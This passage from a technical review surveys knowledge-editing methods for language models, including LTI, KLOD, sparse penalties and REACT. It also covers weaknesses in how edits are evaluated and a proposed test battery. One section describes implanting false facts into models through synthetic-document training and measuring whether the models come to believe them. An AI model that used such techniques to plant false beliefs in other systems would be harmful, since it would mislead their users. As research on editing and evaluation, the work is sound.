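Learn the Inference (LTI), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives the search a different goal. It takes its pattern from the unedited model. When that model reads "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" ahead of the editing prompt, it can use the new fact while leaving some probability for other answers. The edited model should behave the same way without the sentence. The search minimizes

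L = w₁ · L_subject + w₂ · L_output + w₃ · L_fact

L_subject measures how much the vector at "Microsoft" differs between the two models in a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J). L_output is the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions, and L_fact is the usual cross-entropy loss on the edit target.

Because the usual loss is still there, LTI weakens the pull towards certainty without setting a strict limit. For ROME on GPT-J, w₂ is 0.0325 and w₃ is 0.0625. Suppose the unedited model gives "Steve" a probability of 0.6 after reading the sentence. Leaving L_subject aside, the other two terms balance at the probability p for which

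log(p / (1 − p)) − log(0.6 / 0.4) = (w₃ / w₂) / p

The solution is about 0.92. The usual loss alone has no minimum below 1.

The next table gives average probabilities on EVOKE's subject-overlap questions, in percent.

| Model | Editor | Edit target, without LTI | With LTI | Correct answer, without LTI | With LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 35.39 | 19.05 | 2.60 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 22.68 | 7.39 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
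| GPT-J | ROME | 54.15 | 10.18 | 1.80 | 3.52 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 33.45 | 19.96 | 2.90 | 4.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 21.82 | 14.30 | 15.23 | 18.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 39.09 | 9.06 | 8.93 | 10.86 |

LTI lowered the edit target's probability in all six cases, by a third to four fifths. Little of that probability went back to the correct answer. On Llama 2 7B, the correct answer had a probability of 42 percent before any edit and at most 19 percent with LTI. The edits must therefore have weakened the model's other knowledge about the subject, in addition to inflating the target's probability.

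The multi-step questions show the same pattern. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI cut the target's probability from 41 to 11 percent, but the probability of the correct new answer also fell, from 18.0 to 17.2 percent. The correct answer's probability fell slightly in all six combinations of model and editor. Zhang and colleagues take their results to mean that overfitting suppresses correct answers, but it is more exact to say that the target outranks them. The EOS on these questions doubled from 35 to 70 percent because the target became less probable, even though the correct answer was no more probable than before.

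Zhang and colleagues also tested LTI with parts removed, using ROME as the editor. Without the output term, LTI did about as well as ordinary ROME. Without the subject term, it did better than ROME but worse than the full method. They suggest that when nothing constrains the output, the usual loss dominates and raises the target's probability as before. If so, pushing the target toward certainty is an important cause of spillover. But the output term covers every token in the vocabulary, so it may also help by preserving the relative probabilities of the alternatives to "Steve Jobs". The team doesn't report the target's probability on the editing prompt, so it's unclear how much LTI reduced confidence, if at all.

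A later result makes LTI's success harder to interpret. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the learning rate of 0.5 that most descendants of ROME have inherited for the search for the new value. Steps this large push the vector at the subject to an extreme length, and the editor then shrinks it to a cap that is still far outside the normal range. When Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.01 on a Llama 3.1 8B model and changed nothing else, MEMIT alone beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure of edit success and spillover that they report.

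According to Ye and colleagues, the loss still converges at the high learning rate, so both learning rates can fit the edited fact equally well. If that is right, two edits with similar confidence can differ greatly in spillover, depending on which of many possible vectors the search finds. But they don't compare the final probabilities, so the lower learning rate may also have produced a lower probability for the edited fact.

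### A threshold and a preserved distribution

KLOD, published in August 2026, allows the clearest test, because Jeong and colleagues tried its limit on confidence separately from its other parts. The objective has three terms:

L = L_odds + 0.6 · L_other + 1.2 · L_prefix

The first term raises the target's log-odds until its probability p reaches a threshold α, normally 0.85:

L_odds = max(0, log(α / (1 − α)) − log(p / (1 − p)))

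Above the threshold this term is zero and stops pushing. An answer of several tokens has a separate threshold for each token.

The second term, L_other, penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the alternatives to the target. For the prompt "Microsoft was founded by" and the target "Steve", it removes "Steve" from the model's distribution and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. L_other is the KL divergence between this rescaled distribution before and after the edit. If "Bill" was three times as probable as "Paul" before the edit, it should still be three times as probable afterwards, even though both have lost most of their probability to "Steve". A penalty on the full distribution, including "Steve", would oppose the edit itself.

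The third term keeps the model's predictions stable at earlier points in the prompt, such as what might follow "Microsoft was".

Jeong and colleagues trained one matrix in layer 22 of Llama3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 CounterFact edits, making 25 passes in shuffled batches. Their baseline, LocFT-BF, trains the same matrix in the same way with ordinary cross-entropy. Locality is the percentage of top predictions on neighborhood prompts that match the unedited model's. Paraphrase success is the percentage of target tokens that the model predicts correctly when the prompt is reworded. With every objective, more than 99 percent of the edits succeeded on the original prompt.

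| Objective | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 55.83 | 1.87 |
| Threshold 0.85 only | 61.73 | 2.02 |
| Threshold 0.85, stable prompt | 52.70 | 9.15 |
| Cross-entropy, protected alternatives | 54.42 | 26.77 |
| Threshold 0.85, protected alternatives | 52.05 | 41.30 |
| Full KLOD, threshold 0.85 | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| Full KLOD, threshold 1.0 | 62.35 | 19.48 |

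The threshold alone hardly changed locality. Protecting the alternatives raised locality from 1.87 to 26.77, even with ordinary cross-entropy, and adding the threshold to that protection raised it by almost 15 more points.

The last two rows support the same reading. For a threshold of 1.0, the code uses a value one millionth below 1, which requires a log-odds of 13.8 instead of 1.7. Locality then fell by more than half, so aiming for near-certainty does harm. But locality was still ten times as high as with cross-entropy, and paraphrase success was also higher. Some locality can therefore survive high confidence, and limiting confidence doesn't protect locality without other safeguards. On this evidence, confidence contributes to spillover, but its effect depends on what else the objective preserves.

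That conclusion is about damage in general, and spillover is only part of that damage. Jeong and colleagues counted how often a changed prediction had become a token from that record's own edit target. With only the threshold, 98 percent of predictions changed, and 19 percent of all predictions switched to the edit target. With full KLOD, these figures fell to 55 and 12 percent, so most of the improvement was in other errors. The count may also miss some spillover, because after 3,000 edits a prediction can switch to the target of a different edit, which would count as another error.

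These results also don't rule out that the threshold alone reduces spillover. The team gives no such count for plain cross-entropy, and a small improvement can't show up in locality when nearly every prediction has changed. They repeated the comparison on zsRE, where locality was 51.24 with cross-entropy and 50.93 with the threshold alone. But zsRE tests randomly chosen questions, and with the threshold, switches to the edit target accounted for only 0.1 of the 49 points of lost locality, so there was probably almost no spillover to reduce.

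How an objective approaches its limit also affects the result. Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with a version that uses cross-entropy up to the same threshold and then stops. They adjusted this version's protective terms until the two had similar paraphrase success, at 46 and 47 percent. Locality was 37.50 for the cross-entropy version and 44.75 for KLOD. Both versions stop at the same probability for the 2,960 of 3,000 targets that are a single token, so the gap probably comes from how they raise the probability before stopping. Cross-entropy's push weakens as the probability grows, while KLOD's stays constant. The adjusted protective terms may also explain some of the gap.

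Protecting alternatives with L_other helped most when the edit's target was improbable to begin with. Jeong and colleagues divided the CounterFact edits into four groups by the target's probability before editing. Adding L_other to the threshold raised locality by 46 points in the least probable group and 33 in the most probable. Tests with invented facts may therefore overstate how much L_other would improve locality for genuine corrections.

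OVERTONE, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, also softens the training target instead of changing where the edit is made. The method assumes that an editor overfits some tokens of an answer sooner than others, so it smooths each token's target distribution according to how well the model already fits that token. Jeong and colleagues wrote their own version because there was no official code. On the same 3,000 CounterFact edits, their version left locality at 1.83, no better than cross-entropy. Almost all of those answers are a single token long, so there is little uneven overfitting within an answer to correct. On zsRE, however, 77 percent of the answers have several tokens, and OVERTONE still scored 51.00 against 51.24 for cross-entropy.

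### Less damage at the same confidence

Some methods protect other answers without lowering confidence. SADR's penalty on attention was one, since the edit target stayed near 99 percent on the editing prompt while spillover fell. Sparse target optimization, from November 2026, is another. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, add one term to MEMIT's search, a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the value vector:

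λ₁ · ‖v* − Wk‖₁

MEMIT already penalizes the squared length of each change, which shrinks every component. A penalty on absolute values pushes the less useful components towards zero and leaves the important ones almost untouched. Each edit then uses fewer dimensions, so it should overlap less with other edits and with existing knowledge.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a single batch, the top prediction stayed the same on 41.9 percent of unrelated prompts with MEMIT and 70.0 percent with the penalty. The average loss on the edited facts rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161, and both values correspond to a probability of about 98 percent. These losses come from the search for the vectors, before MEMIT writes them into the weights. The edited model was probably no less confident afterwards, since the share of edits it reproduced exactly rose from 92 to nearly 100 percent.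 As with KLOD, the measure on unrelated prompts counts every changed prediction, so it doesn't show how many of the prevented errors were spillover.

*REACT* controls which inputs an edit affects, without changing the original model's weights. A classifier, trained beforehand, predicts whether an input concerns the edited fact. If so, as should happen with rewordings of the edited question, the method adds a vector to the model's hidden states that moves them towards the new answer. It should leave the hidden states unchanged for unrelated questions.

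On Llama 3.1 8B, the edit target's average probability on EVOKE's subject-overlap questions was 0 percent with REACT and 60 percent with MEMIT. REACT's figure is lower than expected, because an unedited model normally gives the target a few tenths of a percent. The correct answer averaged 30 percent with REACT, compared with 55 to 57 percent with three other editors, so an editor can eliminate spillover and still damage what the model knows about the subject. REACT's classifier probably allowed the edit on many of these questions, and the added vector then lowered the probability of both the target and the correct answer.

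### The price in reworded questions

Most of these methods make edits carry over less well to rewordings. With LTI, the share of reworded questions on which the new answer was more probable than the old one fell in all six cases, by 3 to 5 points. This measure may understate the loss, because the new answer can lose much of its probability and still be ahead of the old one. SADR also lowered confidence on reworded prompts.

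KLOD lets the user choose a point along this trade-off. Below a threshold of 0.4, many edits fail even on the original prompt. Above 0.5, most succeed, and further increases improve paraphrase success but reduce locality. Protecting the alternatives more strongly has the opposite effect. When Jeong and colleagues raised the weight on L_other from 0.2 to 0.8, locality rose from 35 to 47, and paraphrase success fell from 48 to 45 percent.

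Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tripled their penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of unchanged top predictions rose from 70 to 83 percent, while accuracy on reworded CounterFact prompts fell from 72 to 62 percent.

The trade-off follows from the illustration if a method only shrinks the shift. A method that also changes which prompts receive the shift can avoid part of the trade-off. On Llama 3.1 8B, REACT gave the new answer on 82 percent of reworded CounterFact prompts, compared with 52 percent for MEMIT, but it failed on 4 percent of the original prompts, while MEMIT failed on almost none.

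Tests with thousands of edits can also hide the drop in success on reworded questions that comes from limiting confidence. This is because the edits in these tests damage one another, and a gentler edit may preserve both earlier edits and unrelated facts. That probably explains why MPES improved paraphrase success in eight of nine cases. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD scored 68 percent on paraphrase success and 29 on locality, against 55 and 8 for cross-entropy. On zsRE, stronger sparsity penalties improved both measures on the same model. EVOKE's comparisons of LTI use single edits, so there are no other edits to damage, and success on reworded questions drops in every comparison.

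## What the usual tests miss

An edited model can pass the usual tests (edit success, paraphrase generalization and locality) and still be worse than it was before the edit. Most of these tests compare a short output with one fixed answer, so they miss errors that appear a few words later and changes in how the model handles unedited facts. Newer tests check for such damage, although some don't compare the edited model with the original.

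### Scores that depend on a reference answer

Locality tests usually check whether the edited model still gives the answer listed in the data set. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues raise three objections to this. The listed answer may not match what the model answered before the edit, because the model didn't know the fact or worded it differently ("MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"). The score may also depend on how well the answer's words go together, since "Institute of Technology" is likely after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. Finally, the tests score each answer as either right or wrong, although an edit can shift the model's predictions by any amount.

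Unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, and only 33 percent of its answers agreed in meaning with the listed ones. Even those answers almost never matched the listed wording exactly. On CounterFact, 51 percent of its answers agreed in meaning. Where they did not, the model still rated the listed answer above the edit target 81 percent of the time. A model can therefore pass many locality questions that it cannot answer correctly.

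The team then used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to this model in a single batch, and varied λ, the weight on preserving other outputs. All scores except KL divergence are percentages.

| λ | Exact match with listed answer | Listed answer beats edit target | KL divergence from unedited model | Same top token | Overlap of top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
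| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

At the lowest λ, the top token changed on a quarter of the prompts, yet the usual comparison with the edit target fell by only 2 points and exact match rose. Liu and colleagues also checked whether each score ranked the settings in the same order as the amount of disturbance at the edited layers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was only 0.20 for exact match but 0.87 for the usual comparison. The usual comparison therefore ranked the settings well, but it changed too little to be useful. It changed more on other models, by 9 points on GPT-2 XL and 17 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

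Their proposed protocol needs no reference answers. It runs the model before and after the edit on the same question and compares the next-token predictions, using KL divergence and the overlap between the k most probable tokens:

overlap = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k

If four of the five most probable tokens remain in the top five after an edit, the overlap is 0.8. This kind of comparison shows differences that the older scores miss. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT were within a point of each other by the usual comparison, but AlphaEdit kept the top token on 71 percent of prompts and MEMIT on 77 percent. On zsRE, the figures were 33 and 46 percent.

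The new scores agreed perfectly with the disturbance at the edited layers, but this is partly because both measure distance from the unedited model. The scores cover only the first token of the answer, and they penalize edits that correct a mistake. An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. WISE, for example, kept the top token on 98 percent of CounterFact prompts, but only 18 percent of its edits succeeded. Overlap doesn't show whether the new top token belongs to the edit target, so a test for spillover must also measure the target's probability.

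### Supplying part of the answer

Many tests of edit success use teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of the answer after reading the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Suppose an edit has failed, and the model gives "Steve" a probability of 0.1 after "Microsoft was founded by". The test supplies "Steve" anyway, and the model then gives "Jobs" a probability of 0.98. A score that counts matching tokens is 50 percent, although the model would have answered "Bill Gates". The probability of the whole name doesn't have this problem, because it is the product of the two probabilities, 0.098.

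In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of test with a more realistic one, in which instructions precede the question, the model writes its own answer until it stops, and another language model judges the result. They built a data set, QAEdit, from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions, and edited the right answers into the model for questions it had got wrong. In the realistic test, six editors on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent in the usual tests. The table gives results for single edits to Llama 3 8B, in percent, with the usual test first and the realistic one second.

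| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6 → 82.0 | 99.9 → 87.7 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 → 80.3 | 99.8 → 88.2 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
| WISE | 85.9 → 9.1 | 80.7 → 21.2 | 91.0 → 12.1 |

Teacher forcing explains only part of these drops. The usual test also gives credit for partly matching answers, puts no instructions before the question, and cuts the output off at the length of the target, which hides whatever the model writes next. Yang and colleagues found that WISE scored badly mainly because its edited models gave the right answer and then added false statements. Almost all CounterFact targets are a single Llama 3 token, so teacher forcing can hardly have raised scores there, and the drop of about 12 points for ROME and MEMIT must have other causes.

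*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports exact-match scores with and without teacher forcing for edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct on zsRE. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's score fell from 96 to 78 percent, and the unedited model's fell from 46 to 18 percent. An editor that changed nothing could therefore appear nearly half successful when tested with teacher forcing.

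The realistic test is better at showing whether an edit has worked, but it shows little about spillover because Yang and colleagues took their locality questions from the random questions in zsRE, which rarely concern the edited subject.

### Whether the edit responds to meaning

If an edit has taught the model that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, the model should be unlikely to complete "Microsoft was not founded by" with "Steve Jobs". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editors with such negated prompts. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and counted how often the model produced exactly the edit target. They also asked the model whether the edited statement was true or false. The table gives the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent.

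| Data set | Target given after original prompt | Target given after negated prompt | Edited statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |

Negation also made little difference during editing. After MEMIT edited a model on negated CounterFact sentences, such as one saying that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, the model still gave the target (English, in this example) after 82 percent of the original, positive prompts.

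Liu and colleagues conclude that editors exploit shortcuts between the subject and the target and largely ignore the words in between. The form of ROME's weight change would lead us to expect the same. The word "not" comes after "Microsoft", so it can't alter what the edit adds at "Microsoft", and only later layers can take it into account. MEMIT-LTI, which trains towards a less extreme output, reduced the failure rate on CounterFact only from 69.4 to 66.9 percent.

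These results have no unedited baseline. An unedited model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", in which case part of the failure is a general weakness with negation. The WikiCounterfact result also contradicts the paper's claim that every editor collapses on every data set, since the nine editors gave the target after only 4 to 8 percent of that data set's negated prompts on this model. In the true-or-false test, the team left out statements that the model had judged true both before and after the edit, so the accuracy mostly measures how often an edit changed "false" to "true".

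Multiple-choice questions provide a similar check with a baseline. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, the model had to choose between its old answer and the new one. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose the new answer 34 percent of the time before any edit, 79 percent after AlphaEdit and 42 percent after RLEdit, an editor that uses reinforcement learning. Yet when the RLEdit model wrote its own answers, it gave the new one 73 percent of the time. The log-probability of its new answer was on average 8.17 higher than that of the old one, a ratio of about 3,500 to 1. A model can therefore give the new fact a much higher probability and still not choose it in another format, although the AlphaEdit result shows that the two measures can agree. Some of RLEdit's failures may reflect poorer handling of multiple-choice questions, since editing can also damage general abilities.

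### Rising uncertainty after a single edit

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* that a model can get a perfect locality score and still give a bad answer, because the usual score checks only the first token. They edited a Llama model to answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams, then asked the same question about his teammate Stephen Curry. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, its answer still began with the Warriors but went on to credit Curry with a championship won with the Toronto Raptors.

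Their test uses six wordings of each question and samples five complete answers to each. A separate model turns every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The test then measures two kinds of spread:

- within a wording, the average distance of the five answers from their mean;
- between wordings, the average distance between those means.

The uncertainty U is the average of the two, and the score is its relative change, (U after − U before) / U before. A score of 0.5 means U has grown by half.

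After single edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, U rose by 12 to 86 percent in every combination of model and data set the team tested. It also rose by 16 to 79 percent with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, so weight changes can't be the only cause.

Greater spread is compatible with near-certainty about the edit target, because the target's high probability applies to a few words after the editing prompt, while U covers whole answers to several wordings. If "Steve Jobs" has a probability of 0.99, five independent samples will all give that name 95 percent of the time. If a rewording lowers the probability to 0.6, they will all give it only 8 percent of the time. This fits the earlier finding that edited models are often underconfident on reworded questions. Even when all five answers name Jobs, they can give different accounts of the founding.

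This test can also miss severe spillover, because a model that answered "Steve Jobs" to every question about Microsoft would have a very low U.

In a small human check on the score, two experts rated answers to 20 questions and related ones on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating fell by 0.4 points after AlphaEdit, 0.6 after ROME and 0.7 after MEMIT, while U rose by 35, 54 and 43 percent. AlphaEdit did the least damage by both measures, but MEMIT lowered the ratings most and ROME raised U most. The ratings from before the edit also differ between editors by up to 1.2 points, although they should be the same if the questions and the model were the same. The check is therefore only weak evidence of a link between rising spread and worse answers.

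### Judging documents about unedited facts

Many systems give a language model retrieved documents to read before it answers. When a document contradicts the model's stored knowledge, the model may answer from either one. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) tested whether 1,000 edits affect this choice for facts about subjects that none of the edits covered.

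The main test used 174 facts that unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct knew confidently. For each one, Anand wrote a passage that agreed with the model's memory and three that contradicted it. One contradicting passage was a genuine update, one was a plain false claim, and one was a false claim that invoked an authority without support. If the question was who founded Amazon, for example, a passage might name someone other than Jeff Bezos. The score compares the two answers after the model has read the passage:

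M = log P(other answer) − log P(remembered answer)

The sign shows which answer the model favors, and the distance from zero shows how confidently.

A system that can decline to answer needs to be more confident in its right decisions than in its wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve measures this. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, starting with those it is most confident about, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose two models each make four decisions and get three right. Model A is wrong only on its least confident decision, and model B only on its most confident one.

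| Decisions answered | Coverage | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average risk, so lower is better. It is 0.06 for model A and 0.52 for model B. Multiplying every confidence score by the same number doesn't change the order of the decisions, so it doesn't change AURC either.

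Anand made the edits with MEMIT and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table includes a cautious LoRA setting and, for comparison, two random changes to the weights. It also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
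|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA, 1,000 edits | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

With cautious LoRA, the MMLU score didn't change, but AURC rose about twenty times as much as with matched noise. The error rate in the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 0.217 to 0.342. Expected calibration error rose only from 0.296 to 0.299, so an ordinary calibration test would have missed the damage.

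After LoRA editing, the model typically relied more on its remembered answers, while after MEMIT editing it relied more on the documents. In both cases, its confidence became a poorer guide to which decisions were right. This harm can occur even when no edit target appears in an answer, so it is separate from spillover.

Editing with LoRA did damage the model, tripling its perplexity. The strongest noise raised perplexity almost as much as LoRA did and AURC somewhat less, but it also made MMLU scores collapse. General damage of the kind that noise causes therefore doesn't explain the LoRA result. Fine-tuning might still cause the harm, whatever facts it teaches. Anand tested this for a more aggressive LoRA setting by training each edit towards another fact's target. After 100 edits, these mismatched targets narrowed the spread of the scores about as much as the real ones did, so Anand treats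 that setting's result as an artifact of fine-tuning. At 1,000 edits, training on mismatched targets damaged the model too much for a useful comparison.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Cautious LoRA raised AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three runs that differed only in the order of the same 1,000 edits. Each rise was more than ten times the largest rise from matched noise, which is good evidence of harm on this model, but the runs varied too much to give a reliable estimate of its size.

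Anand also tested complete answers written with retrieved documents. Qwen's accuracy fell from 59 percent before editing to 47 percent with cautious LoRA and 45 percent with MEMIT. Every question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, which is a harsher test than normal use. For MEMIT, the new confidence scores did little better than chance at predicting which answers would fail.

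In the same experiments, AlphaEdit on Qwen and MEMIT on Mistral fell to about chance on MMLU, although edit success stayed at 100 percent and locality looked normal. AlphaEdit's collapse depended on the order of the edits and the batch size. Its MMLU score was 0.52 with another order, and 0.58 with batches of 200 instead of 100.

### Probing for belief

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Researchers train it on statements known to be true or false, then apply it to the edited statement. If the probe classifies "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" as true, that is evidence of belief beyond the probability the model assigns to "Steve Jobs" after a prompt.

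Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used both probes and tests of behavior on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and others absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They tried prompts, AlphaEdit and training on synthetic documents. For the training, another model wrote 40,000 documents per fact, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, and the team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

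Training on documents often produced facts that the model used in related tasks, defended when challenged and represented internally much like true ones. A model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false temperature in practical tasks. Absurd facts held up less well, and probes of the model's internal representations could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. Facts supplied in a prompt affected the model's behavior but were also represented differently from genuine knowledge. AlphaEdit did poorly across the tests, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the researchers had to break a detailed story into many single-sentence edits.

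Document training can also cause spillover. A model trained only on generated documents brought up the implanted fact too readily in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding web documents to the training data and by starting each generated document with a marker that the model didn't learn to produce.

A probe can respond to plausibility or familiar wording rather than truth, and editing may shift the activations it uses. Testers should therefore check that the probe still separates other true and false statements in the edited model. Even a reliable probe may not predict behavior in every setting. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

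### A short battery for one edit

To test the Microsoft edit, a tester could run the following checks on both the edited and the unedited model. The prompt counts are suggestions.

| Check | Prompts | Scores | Unedited baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success and inflation | The editing prompt and six rewordings | Probability of "Steve Jobs"; full answers without teacher forcing | Same prompts, plus the probability of the right founder for 20 companies the model knows |
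| Subject overlap | Ten questions about Microsoft's founding date, headquarters and so on | Probabilities of "Steve Jobs" and the right answer; overlap of the top ten tokens | Same questions |
| Relation overlap | Ten questions about who founded other companies | Same as for subject overlap | Same questions |
| Subject mentioned first | "Microsoft is a large company. Amazon was founded by" and nine similar prompts | Probability of "Steve Jobs" | Same prompts, with and without the first sentence |
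| Multi-step | Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Probabilities of "Reed College", "Harvard" and "Steve Jobs" | Same question, with and without the new fact in the prompt |
| Meaning | "Microsoft was not founded by"; a true-or-false question; a choice between Gates and Jobs in both orders | Probability of "Steve Jobs" after the negated prompt; answers to the other two | Same prompts, plus the probability of "Bill Gates" after the negated one |
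| Stability | Five sampled answers to each of six wordings | Number naming Jobs, Gates or someone else; later contradictions | Same wordings and sampling settings |

The relation-overlap questions should leave out companies that Jobs did found, such as Apple. For the negated prompt, the most useful baseline is the probability of "Bill Gates" in the unedited model, because it shows how well the model handled negation before the edit.

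With so few prompts, a tester should look at each result as well as the averages, because answering "Steve Jobs" to even one question about a founding date is a clear failure. The tester should also keep results for the edited fact separate from results for other questions.

As a control, the tester could start again from the unedited model and use the same editor and settings to write in the old fact, "Microsoft was founded by Bill Gates". If the model then answers "Bill Gates" when asked for the founding date, the spillover can't be due to the Jobs edit being false. After many edits, the battery should also include MMLU, perplexity and a risk-coverage test on facts unrelated to any edit.
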